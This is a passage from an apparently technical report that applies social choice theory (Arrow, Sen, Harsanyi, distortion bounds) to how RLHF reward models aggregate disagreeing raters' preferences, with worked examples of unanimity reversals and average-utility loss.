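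### Cardinal utilities without a common unit

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by replacing each person's ranking with a utility function, which let him study how much information a group needs to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. He found that cardinal utilities are not enough if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's.

Without such comparisons, each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent. For the two friends from the start, suppose Ana values the curry at 6 and the soup at 5, while Ben values the curry at 1 and the soup at 9. The soup has the higher total, 14 to 7. With Ana's utilities multiplied by ten, the curry has the higher total, 61 to 59. If the two sets of numbers contain the same information, the group can't base its choice on the sum.

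If independence still holds, the same reasoning rules out every other use of the numbers. Independence now requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on people's utilities for A and B. If a person prefers A, their utility for A is larger than their utility for B. Choosing a new zero and unit can turn these utilities into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0 or 100 and 3. The group's ranking must not depend on that choice, so it can use only the order of each person's two utilities. That is the information Arrow started with, so his theorem applies again.

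The situation changes if people share a common unit, even if each keeps a separate zero. The group can then add up differences in utility:

$$A \text{ ranks above } B \iff \sum_i \big[u_i(A)-u_i(B)\big] > 0,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of person $i$. This rule accepts any utilities, always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also satisfies the utility version of independence, because a change in anyone's opinion of C leaves the sum for A and B as it was. Averaging ratings works for the same reason, but only if an extra point from one judge is worth as much as an extra point from another.

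John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding utilities in 1955. His theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole have preferences over gambles that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c.$$

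This looks promising for RLHF because a policy is a gamble over responses, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Halving Ana's utilities and doubling her weight gives the same result, so choosing the weights still requires deciding how one person's utilities compare with another's.

The axioms of expected utility are also demanding. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, argues that RLHF relies on them to justify a single reward, although almost none of them hold for raters. Raters' preferences, he argues, drift, depend on framing and can be intransitive. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) derives a utilitarian sum from Arrow's conditions, for choices that include mixtures of options and without requiring transitivity. But the conditions exclude differences in how strongly individuals prefer one option to another, and the resulting rule follows the majority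 whenever it compares two unmixed options. The sum therefore leaves out strength of preference, which is what made adding utilities attractive.

### Rater noise as the common unit

The Bradley-Terry model implicitly puts every rater's preferences on a common scale, because it measures them in units of noise and assumes that the noise is the same for all raters. With enough repeated labels from each rater, developers could fit each rater's utilities separately and add them up. By leaving individual noise scales out of the formula, they would have treated one person's utilities as comparable with another's.

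This unit has some merit because it can be estimated from behaviour and raters can't give themselves more influence just by claiming to feel strongly. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested something similar in 1881, when he treated just-noticeable increases in pleasure as equal for everyone.

But a rater's consistency depends on her attention and expertise as well as on how much she cares, as the examples of the hurried rater and the medical answers showed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that, without further assumptions, we can't infer reward from choices, because many combinations of reward, attention and default habits predict the same choices.

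If raters look closely at some pairs and skim others, there may also be no reward that fits the data, because Bradley-Terry distances have to add up across pairs and generally won't in this case. Whitfill and Slocum report that Bradley-Terry poorly predicts the strengths of preference that labelers state directly. There is little reason to think that noise, though a convenient unit for fitting a model, measures how much an outcome matters to a person.

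Pooled training assumes a common unit but doesn't add up raters' utilities in it, which is the one thing that would make the unit useful here. Suppose three raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and two choose B over A 99.9% of the time. In noise units, each of the three prefers A by 2.20 and each of the two prefers B by 6.91, so the sum favours B by 13.8 to 6.6. But A's pooled win share is 54%, so the reward model puts A ahead by 0.16. A rater contributes at most one vote per comparison, however strong their preference.

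The unit doesn't exist for the five raters in the sleep example, because each rater's choices are perfectly consistent and so contain no noise. The model treats the raters' disagreement with each other as noise.

### Mishra's argument from impossibility to policy

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws consequences for AI policy from Arrow's theorem and a result by Sen. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically. Two companies whose raters have the same preferences could end up with different models if they use different rules. Mishra therefore wants developers to disclose their voting rules, for instance in a model card, which describes a model's properties. He would prefer that they all agree on one rule, but admits that it isn't obvious how.

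In Mishra's example, the winner depends on the voting rule. Of the raters, 30% rank three outputs X-Y-Z, 45% rank them Y-Z-X and 25% rank them Z-X-Y. If the output with the most first places wins, the winner is Y. If the output with the fewest first places is dropped and its votes pass to those raters' second choice, X wins with 55%. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) A pooled reward model would score Y highest and X, the winner under the second rule, lowest, with average win shares of 0.60 and 0.425.

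The example supports disclosure because it shows that reasonable methods disagree. Arrow's theorem shows only that no method meets all five conditions, not that reasonable methods disagree, and people can still agree on a rule that breaks one condition. A useful disclosure would have to cover more than the name of the rule, because the winner under pooled training depends on which pairs raters compare and how often.

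Mishra's second argument relies on Sen's liberal paradox of 1970. Sen proved that no rule that works for every combination of preferences can both respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own. Mishra illustrates the paradox with three statements about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, and the matter is complicated. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist".

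The paradox appears if the first rater decides between "fascist" and "not fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated". "Fascist" then ranks above "not fascist", which ranks above "complicated". But both raters prefer "complicated" to "fascist", so the ranking is a cycle. Mishra applies the raters' rights to different pairs, which produces no contradiction.

Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He recommends models for specific groups or tasks instead. The inference goes too far, because the theorem shows only that no rule can guarantee these rights for all possible preferences, which doesn't imply that every actual user will lose out. The theorem also assumes that each person has a private sphere, but a statement about a party that a chatbot shows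 to everyone isn't obviously a private matter for any one rater.

A model that gives each user a different answer could let users decide about their own answers. Conflict would then arise only if people also cared about the answers others received. Stanford's textbook chapter calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. The paradox is therefore a concern for content moderation but poses little difficulty for tastes in length or tone.

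Arrow's theorem gives no special support to narrow models either, because it applies to groups as small as two people, so splitting users into groups doesn't avoid it. There is a good practical reason to use narrow models if people within a group have more similar preferences, but that has to be shown for each group.

### Elections and reward models

Dai and Fleisig point out that reward models differ from elections because the possible responses are unlimited, labels are sparse and the scores must extend to new text. They add that the raters may not represent the people who will use the model.

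Arrow's theorem can still apply when the options are unlimited and the labels are sparse. Suppose each rater has a full ranking, and a fixed schedule determines which pairs each of them judges. The labels then depend only on the rankings, and so does the order of the final scores. A rule that uses only part of the rankings is still the kind Arrow studied, so it must break at least one of his conditions. If the schedule is random, the result is random too, which puts it outside Arrow's framework but hardly makes it fairer.

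Generalisation matters more, because a reward model that learns anything about unseen text from its labels will violate independence. When it ranks two responses that nobody has rated, it can rely only on labels for other responses. Changing those labels might change the ranking, even if everyone's opinion of the two new responses stayed the same. Developers can't sensibly demand that a reward model never use other comparisons, but they can object when the wrong ones affect a ranking, such as when a clumsy answer that no rater ranks first determines which of two good answers wins.

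Dai and Fleisig respond by adapting some of voting theory's conditions to reward models. Their version of unanimity covers new responses and new raters. If everyone in the population values one response more than another by at least a margin $\varepsilon$, the preferred response's score must also be higher by at least $\varepsilon$. This assumes that the raters' rewards and the model's scores use the same scale.

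The assumption matters more in their version of the Condorcet condition, which they intend to capture majority preference. The condition requires one response to score higher than another if its average reward across the population is higher. This average can go against the majority. If three raters prefer A by one point and two prefer B by two points, the average favours B by 0.2 points. The condition therefore describes average utility, which needs the common unit that ordinal labels don't provide.

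They rightly warn that it is naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that a democracy based on direct public input can't work, because the properties worth having depend on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda rule often works well but that important moral decisions may call for majority rule. They also contrast choosing the best way to explain a maths problem with choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory, but pooled training applies the same rule to both choices.

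## How fitting one function to all comparisons can reverse a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one response to another, pooled training gives the preferred response a higher score, provided that each response can be scored independently. Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that Bradley-Terry has this property when the reward function can take any form.

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently. A single network scores every response, so changing its parameters to raise one score also moves many others. This lets the model score text that nobody has rated, but it also means the model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater.

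### The theorem

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest model of this kind. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of numerical features, $\phi(y)$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$. Training chooses only the weights $\theta$. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the final layer that outputs the score.

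The setting is otherwise generous. Every rater ranks all the responses, and each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features, with weights of her own. Any failure is therefore not due to missing labels or incoherent raters. Training minimises

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\ell$ is a loss that penalises the model for scoring $b$ above $a$. Bradley-Terry uses $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{z})$.

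The theorem covers any loss $\ell$ that takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. For every such loss, there are responses and raters for which all the raters prefer one response to another but the fitted reward ranks the preferred response lower. The same cases violate a majority condition, which requires the model to produce the majority's ranking if the majority's choices form a ranking that some set of weights could produce.

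### An example with two features

Suppose a model has written four answers that differ only in clarity and detail, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Five raters value both qualities, but three give clarity ten times the weight of detail and the other two do the reverse. The first group ranks the answers D, E, G, F and the second ranks them G, F, E, D. All five prefer G to F because G is as clear as F and has more detail.

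The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit when raters compare every pair equally often, with F's score set to zero.

| Answer | Clarity | Detail | Free score | Score from two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| F | 1 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| G | 1 | 9 | 1.08 | −0.02 |

G ties for first place with free scores but comes last with two weights. The fitted weights are about 0.041 for clarity and −0.020 for detail, so more detail lowers the score even though every rater likes detail.

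The negative weight on detail comes from the pairs that raters disagree on. Three of the five prefer E to F, and three of the five prefer D to E, so fitting pushes the two score gaps towards the same size. E is one point clearer than F, while D is seven points clearer than E, so if clarity alone counted, the second gap would be seven times the first. F has six more points of detail than E, so a negative weight on detail widens the first gap and brings the two closer together.

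The unanimous preference for G over F pushes the weight on detail up only weakly, because a small change in that weight changes the gap between F and G by the same amount and the gap between E and G by seven times as much. Fitting the disputed pairs better therefore reduces the total loss by more than putting F and G in the right order would. This would also happen if a few raters had clicked F by accident, since the push towards G would then be even weaker.

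A lead of 0.02 for the wrong answer hardly matters on its own, but the weight that produces it also applies to new answers. If a new answer H is as clear as D and scores 10 for detail, every rater would prefer H to D, but the model scores H 0.18 lower. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that initially wrote the two equally often would end up writing H about a sixth as often as D.

### The general construction

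Ge and colleagues start with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with features $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. A majority ranks them in that order and everyone else ranks them in reverse. If the majority is two-thirds, the scores that minimize the logistic loss are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The feature weights are then about 0.47 and 0, so the second feature has no effect on the scores.

They then add a near-copy of each response. If each copy had exactly the same features as its original, every comparison between different responses would simply appear four times, and the best weights would stay the same. A tiny shift in the copies moves the weights only slightly. This leaves room to place the copy of $c$ at $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Majority raters with weights of 1 and 3 prefer the copy to $c$, and so do minority raters with weights of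 −1 and 0. The model ignores the second feature almost entirely, so it scores the copy about $0.47\varepsilon$ below $c$. (The paper gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put the copy below $c$, but 1 and 3 work.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the result as a trade-off between comparisons when the size of the weights is limited. They show that if the weights are capped, the fitted model can contradict even a single rater. All the permitted weight goes to the direction that separates the responses that are far apart, and the model ranks a close pair wrongly. With several raters, no explicit cap is necessary. On a disputed pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss because it badly mispredicts somebody's label, so disagreement itself keeps the weights small.

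### A voting rule that preserves unanimity

Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels fixes violations of their majority condition but can still violate unanimity. The same is true of any rule for linear rewards that uses only the winner of each majority contest, because a weighted sum can't produce every ranking.

The proof uses one response near the centre of the feature space and eight others around it. A majority prefers the central response to each of the others, but for any choice of weights at least one outer response scores higher, so the rule must rank some outer response above the central one. Whichever outer response that is, a group of five raters can have preferences that produce the same majority results even though all five prefer the central response to it.

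Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (the economists' term for unanimity). It allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, because each rater's own ranking qualifies. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list.

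The rule satisfies unanimity and the majority condition. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the raters do, and the winner never loses first place because a rater moves it up. However, the rule can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of raters but a different one when the groups are combined.

The rule tests whether a response can take the next place by solving a linear program, which here means looking for weights that satisfy a list of inequalities. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. This is manageable for a hundred responses, but InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had at least four responses each, and ranking them all together could require billions of programs. The rule also requires the majority's choice and any unanimous preference for every pair of responses, although Ge and colleagues suggest developers could estimate these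 from samples.

Another drawback is that the rule determines only an order, so developers who want to train a policy on the scores would still need another way to set the distances between them. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

### More flexible reward functions

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more complex than a weighted sum. It can fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitable limits on its parameters. In both cases, two features and three raters are enough to cause a failure.

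These proofs fix the degree or width first, then construct responses for which a model of that degree or width fails. For polynomials of degree $k$, the construction uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. If the responses are fixed first and have distinct features, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each one any score. Unanimity would then hold for those responses, as it does when each response's score is free. The theorems therefore apply to models that are too simple for their data, and they don't show that a given large network will fail on a given dataset.

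Another option is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, linear rewards can satisfy unanimity even on pairs that nobody compared, if the differences between paired responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. The majority condition can still fail. The mix of comparisons matters in the clarity example too, where G would score just above F if raters compared those two twice as often as any other pair. But developers pair up whatever responses their models write, and the differences between those responses are far from evenly spread across directions.

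### Richer representations and cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers what happens when the features change. Its reward model turns each response into a representation $\phi$. The score can be any function of $\phi$, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score.

They measure how far the model's loss, $\mathcal{L}(r)$, exceeds $\mathcal{L}^*$, the loss of a predictor that knows every win share. This excess has two parts:

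$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

Here $p$ is the win share for a pair, $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average win share over all pairs with the same representation, and $\Delta r$ is the difference in score. The first part is the information lost in the representation. The second is the error from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale.

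In their example, three responses form a majority cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a win share of two-thirds. A coarse representation that merges the first and third responses has to predict an even split between them instead of two-thirds. A finer representation that separates all three still can't fit the cycle, because the log-odds around it add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, while score differences around any cycle add up to zero.

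Refining the representation therefore reduces the first loss and can increase the second. Dong and colleagues measured both losses in simulated data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human preferences between chatbot answers. As the representation grew, the first loss fell, the second rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

A larger representation can't worsen the best attainable total if it keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, because the model can ignore the additional detail. In the three-response example, the best total is the same for both representations. Where the measured total rose, the likely causes are incomplete fitting, sampling error or larger representations that lost some of the earlier distinctions. The decomposition shows where the loss comes from, but it isn't a reason to prefer a coarser reward model.

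Richer representations should help preserve unanimous preferences. Once the model can score each compared response independently, its scores will agree with every unanimous preference among those responses. Cycles are a separate problem, since the reversal in the clarity example happened even though the majority preferences there form no cycle.

### Does this happen in large reward models?

Many reward models don't keep their features fixed, and Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case. A network that learns its own features could find one that separates F from G without changing the other answers' scores. In the example, two additional features that varied independently across the answers would be more than enough, since three features are enough to score four answers freely relative to one another. A large network has thousands of features and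 billions of parameters, so exact reversals like those in these proofs may well be rare among the pairs it was trained on.

But developers need scores for new text, so they don't want a network to use all of that freedom. A model that generalises has to treat similar responses alike, which ties their scores together. The risk of reversing a unanimous preference is greatest when a quality that everyone likes tends to appear in responses that the majority rejects for another reason, as detail did in the example. Even a network flexible enough to fit the training pairs may misrank an unseen response such as H.

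Another objection is that large groups are almost never unanimous. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but point out that every standard voting rule respects unanimity, so a method that doesn't fails to reflect the strongest possible agreement. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of guiding comparisons with a list of principles. A reversal would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

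None of these papers measures how often reversals occur in a reward model trained on human comparisons of language-model responses. Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy offer proofs, and Dong and colleagues measure excess loss and cycles in their experiments. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure the frequency of reversals either, because a model may rank a clear case wrongly for lack of knowledge or data. A direct test would use a dataset that records each rater's label, such as MultiPref, and count the unanimous training pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Retraining without the disputed pairs would then help to show whether disagreement on those pairs had caused the errors, if the comparison allowed for the smaller amount of data.

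## What comparisons cannot reveal about average utility

Average utility is the mean, over raters, of how much each values a response. It is meaningful only if raters share a common unit. Even if they do, and every rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same noise scale, a developer with unlimited pooled labels can't always tell which of two responses has the higher average utility.

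### A mild majority and a strong minority

Let 70% of raters value response A over response B by 1, and the other 30% value B over A by 5. On average B is better by 0.8, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Raters in the first group pick A with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and those in the second with probability $\sigma(-5)=0.007$. A's win share in the pooled labels is therefore

$$0.7\times 0.731 + 0.3\times 0.007 = 0.514.$$

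The log-odds of 0.514 are 0.055, so the reward model scores A above B by 0.055 and gets the order wrong.

In another population, every rater values A over B by 0.055. These raters also pick A 51.4% of the time, but here A is better on average, unlike in the first population. If each label comes from a different, unidentified rater, the two populations produce the same data, however many labels the developer collects. Whichever option a method chooses from this data, it will be wrong for one of the populations. A different loss or a larger network can't fix this, because the labels don't show which population they came from.

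Even if the 30% valued B over A by 100, the first group's votes alone would still give A the win in 51.2% of all comparisons.

### Why the curve hides the answer

The problem is that the link function is curved. A preference of 1 raises the probability of a choice by 0.23 above an even chance. A preference of 5 is five times as strong but raises it by 0.49, only about twice as much. The logistic curve is steep around zero and nearly flat at 5, so a win share reflects mild preferences nearly in proportion to their strength but greatly understates strong ones.

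The problem would disappear if the curve were a straight line, because averaging a straight line over raters gives the same result as applying it to the average gap. Suppose raters picked A with probability $0.5+0.1d$, where $d$ is the value of A minus that of B. With an average gap of −0.8, A's win share would be 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.42, and B would correctly rank first. But no straight line can work for gaps of every size, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

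Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the link function is linear, two populations can have identical win shares but different average utilities, even for a single prompt with two responses. This result covers the logistic curve, Thurstone's normal curve and raters who make no errors.

### How much average utility pooled training can lose

A developer who can't always find the best response might settle for one that is nearly as good. To measure the possible loss, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, borrow the idea of distortion from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best attainable average utility and that of the policy a method chooses from the labels:

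$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\; \frac{\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}[u(\pi)]}{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}[u(\hat\pi)]}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of raters, $u$ is one rater's utility function and $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 4 means it may achieve only a quarter of the highest average utility available.

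The bounds assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. A larger $\eta$ means that raters more reliably pick the response with higher utility. (Gölz and colleagues call this parameter $\beta$, but this report already uses $\beta$ for the KL coefficient.) If raters pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\eta$ is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

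The 70/30 example fits this scale if a gap of 5 spans the whole range and each rater's less preferred response is worth 0. Then $\eta$ is 5, and the average worth is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B. Pooled training picks A, so the ratio is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1.

When each rater supplies only one comparison, no rule can avoid losses of this kind. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population in which every pair splits evenly. With $\eta=4.6$, for instance, 18.7% of raters might value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every win share is then one half, and nothing in the data points to the special response, although its average utility is 0.187 and that of the others 0.081. A rule can only guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. As the mild preferences shrink towards zero, the ratio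 approaches

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The formula is a measure of curvature. It divides the slope of the choice curve at zero by its average slope up to a gap of 1. At $\eta=4.6$ those slopes are 1.15 and 0.49, which gives 2.34.

Pooled training can do worse. Without the KL penalty, the policy always produces the response with the highest score, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of this policy is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and at most the square of the expression above, which grows like $\eta^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026, preprint) lowers the upper bound to twice the expression, so the distortion is close to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so training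 on majority labels offers no better guarantee than training on all labels.

| Share of raters' choices for a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | $\eta$ | Lower limit for any rule with one comparison per rater | Upper limit for pooled training (Gölz and colleagues) | Upper limit for pooled training (Alipour and Goyal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.64 | 2.68 | 3.27 |
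| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 | 6.92 |

Both upper limits are proven, so the smaller one applies in each row. The newer limit is smaller only if raters choose the worthless response less than about 2% of the time.

The guarantees get worse as raters get more reliable, because noise keeps choice probabilities in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight. With no noise, the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which extra noise corrects the result. Half of the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for the first. If raters compare all pairs equally often, pooled training ranks the first response above the second, but doubling the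 noise reverses their order. This doesn't justify hiring careless raters, because noisier choices require more labels and random clicks unrelated to value don't straighten the curve.

Alipour and Goyal also prove that, for large $\eta$, a rule must have a distortion of at least about $0.625\,\eta$ if it always picks a single winner and uses only win shares rounded to a fixed precision. To reach $\eta/2$, a rule must be able to randomise between responses, as in Nash learning, which a later section describes.

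### Exponential losses under the KL penalty

In practice, the policy also has to stay near the reference model. Gölz and colleagues model this as a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and show that every policy trained with a penalty is also optimal under some such limit. Under such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

The proof uses three responses, called excellent, fair and niche here. Nearly all raters value the excellent response at 1, the fair one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0, but 3 raters in 10,000 value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. With $\eta=10$, the niche response wins 0.035% of its comparisons with the excellent one because of those few raters, and the fair response wins 0.027%. If raters compare the fair and niche responses almost exclusively with the excellent one, the reward model therefore scores niche above fair, although the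 fair response has about 330 times the average utility of the niche one.

The mistake is harmless if the policy can switch to the excellent response, which scores highest. But if the reference model almost never writes that response, the KL limit prevents the switch. The policy can still shift probability freely between the other two, and it puts nearly all its probability on the niche one. If the utilities are the same, $\eta=4.6$ and 2% of raters are admirers, the fair response would have about five times the average utility of the niche one.

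The example with $\eta=10$ requires raters to see the excellent response more than 6,000 times as often as either of the others, even though the reference model hardly ever writes it. InstructGPT's pipeline was far from this, because its reference model had also written most of the responses that contractors compared. For the case where the compared responses are drawn exactly from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues show only that the distortion is at least about $\eta$, and leave open how much larger it can be. Developers who train on comparisons of other models' responses can be less sure that the two sources match.

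*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, revisits the exponential result with a closer analysis of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the source of the comparisons and the reference model, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

The way responses are paired for raters also matters. If the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, the Bradley-Terry fit may no longer follow the Borda rule, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then be unbounded for any $\eta$. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, which also fits a Bradley-Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often. A language model below the top of the ranking might serve some users better, and might even serve users better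 on average.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, because the two methods produce the same policy when the policy can take any form.

### What the worst case implies

A lower bound on distortion shows that there is at least one population of raters for which a method does badly. It doesn't show that real raters resemble that population, or how much average utility a typical reward model loses. If all raters share one reward, for example, pooled training finds the best response. A method with lower distortion also won't necessarily do better on a given dataset, since it may do worse in ordinary cases in order to protect against rare ones.

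The upper limits are more reassuring because they hold for every population that meets the assumptions, but those assumptions are strong. All raters must have the same $\eta$, which rules out a mixture of careful and hurried raters. There must be unlimited labels, the raters must represent the users, and the reward model must be able to score each response independently. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and leave out generalisation to new text, which can reverse even a unanimous preference.

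Distortion is a ratio, so besides needing a common unit, it depends on where each rater's scale has its zero. In the 70/30 example, the majority valued A at 0.2 and B at 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. If they valued A at 1 and B at 0.8 instead, they would make the same choices, and B would still be better on average by 0.16. But the averages would be 0.70 for A and 0.86 for B, and the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.2.

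Shirali and colleagues looked for the same disagreement between rules in survey data. One example used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning, then combined the groups. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, while the Borda rule ranked "not too likely" first, even though it was no group's first choice. Moderately changing how often each answer served as an opponent also changed the Borda winner. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, so the problem can occur without a contrived population. However, they selected this question for illustration, and they inferred strength of preference from how often people chose each answer, so the average reward also depends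 on an assumption about noise.

### The variance that pooled training leaves out

When raters disagree, the pooled win share depends on how far apart their preferences are as well as on the average preference. Let $\Delta_u$ be the gap in value between two responses for a rater of type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. Pooled training treats the win share as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

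$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u].$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to the average gap, so moderate disagreement among raters pulls the win share towards one half. Two pairs with the same average gap will therefore get different score gaps if raters are divided about one and agree about the other.

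In the 70/30 example, $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$ is 0.31, well below the actual win share of 0.514. The variance is 7.56, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.62, which is too high because the approximation is most accurate when preferences are close together.

Shirali and colleagues use the formula to correct DPO. They replace the usual predicted probability in the loss with the corrected one, using an estimate of the variance for each pair. In theory, the correction should be applied at full strength, but stronger corrections worked even better in their experiments.

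A developer can't estimate the variance from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues prove this for a broad class of estimators that includes most practical learning methods. They also prove that, under any continuous model of choice, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. One of their proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem. Their corrected version of DPO requires the developer to know that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person is.

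### A second label from the same rater

Repeating the 70/30 comparison shows what a second label adds. If each rater judges A and B twice, and answers afresh each time, the divided population picks A both times in 37% of cases and changes its answer in 28%. In the population where everyone prefers A by 0.055, the same figures are 26% and 50%. The two populations looked identical with one label per rater, and now they are easy to tell apart. (If raters simply remember their first answer, the second adds nothing.)

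But two labels on one pair don't determine average utility. Suppose that in a third population, half of the raters value A over B by 1.70 and the other half value B over A by 1.50. This population matches the 70/30 population on both figures, but its average utility favours A by 0.10, while the 70/30 population's favours B by 0.8. Developers need further assumptions or more varied questions to identify the preferences.

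Halpern and colleagues describe two results of this kind. Both assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that raters differ only in these weights. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, while a 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues assumes that raters never make errors. Under what Halpern and colleagues call mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types. The second comparison shows which preferences go together, such as whether the people who choose brief answers also choose informal ones.

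With the distribution of types, a developer could calculate average utility or pursue a different aim, such as avoiding responses that some people strongly dislike. One comparison per rater doesn't allow that choice, because it can't distinguish raters who are all indifferent from raters who are evenly split. Even with the distribution, a developer would still need to choose the aim carefully, because Bradley-Terry leaves the zero of each rater's utility scale arbitrary. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where those zeros are set. Maximising the product of utilities, or the utility of the worst-off group, requires a meaningful zero.

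### Feedback from every type of rater

Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer who can get a label on every pair from each type of rater. In that case, there is a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, subject to the KL penalty, as the data grow. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why unanimous labels are so informative. Each rater's odds of choosing A over B are $e^{\Delta_u}$. If the members of a fixed panel choose independently, the odds that they all pick A instead of all picking B are the product of their individual odds:

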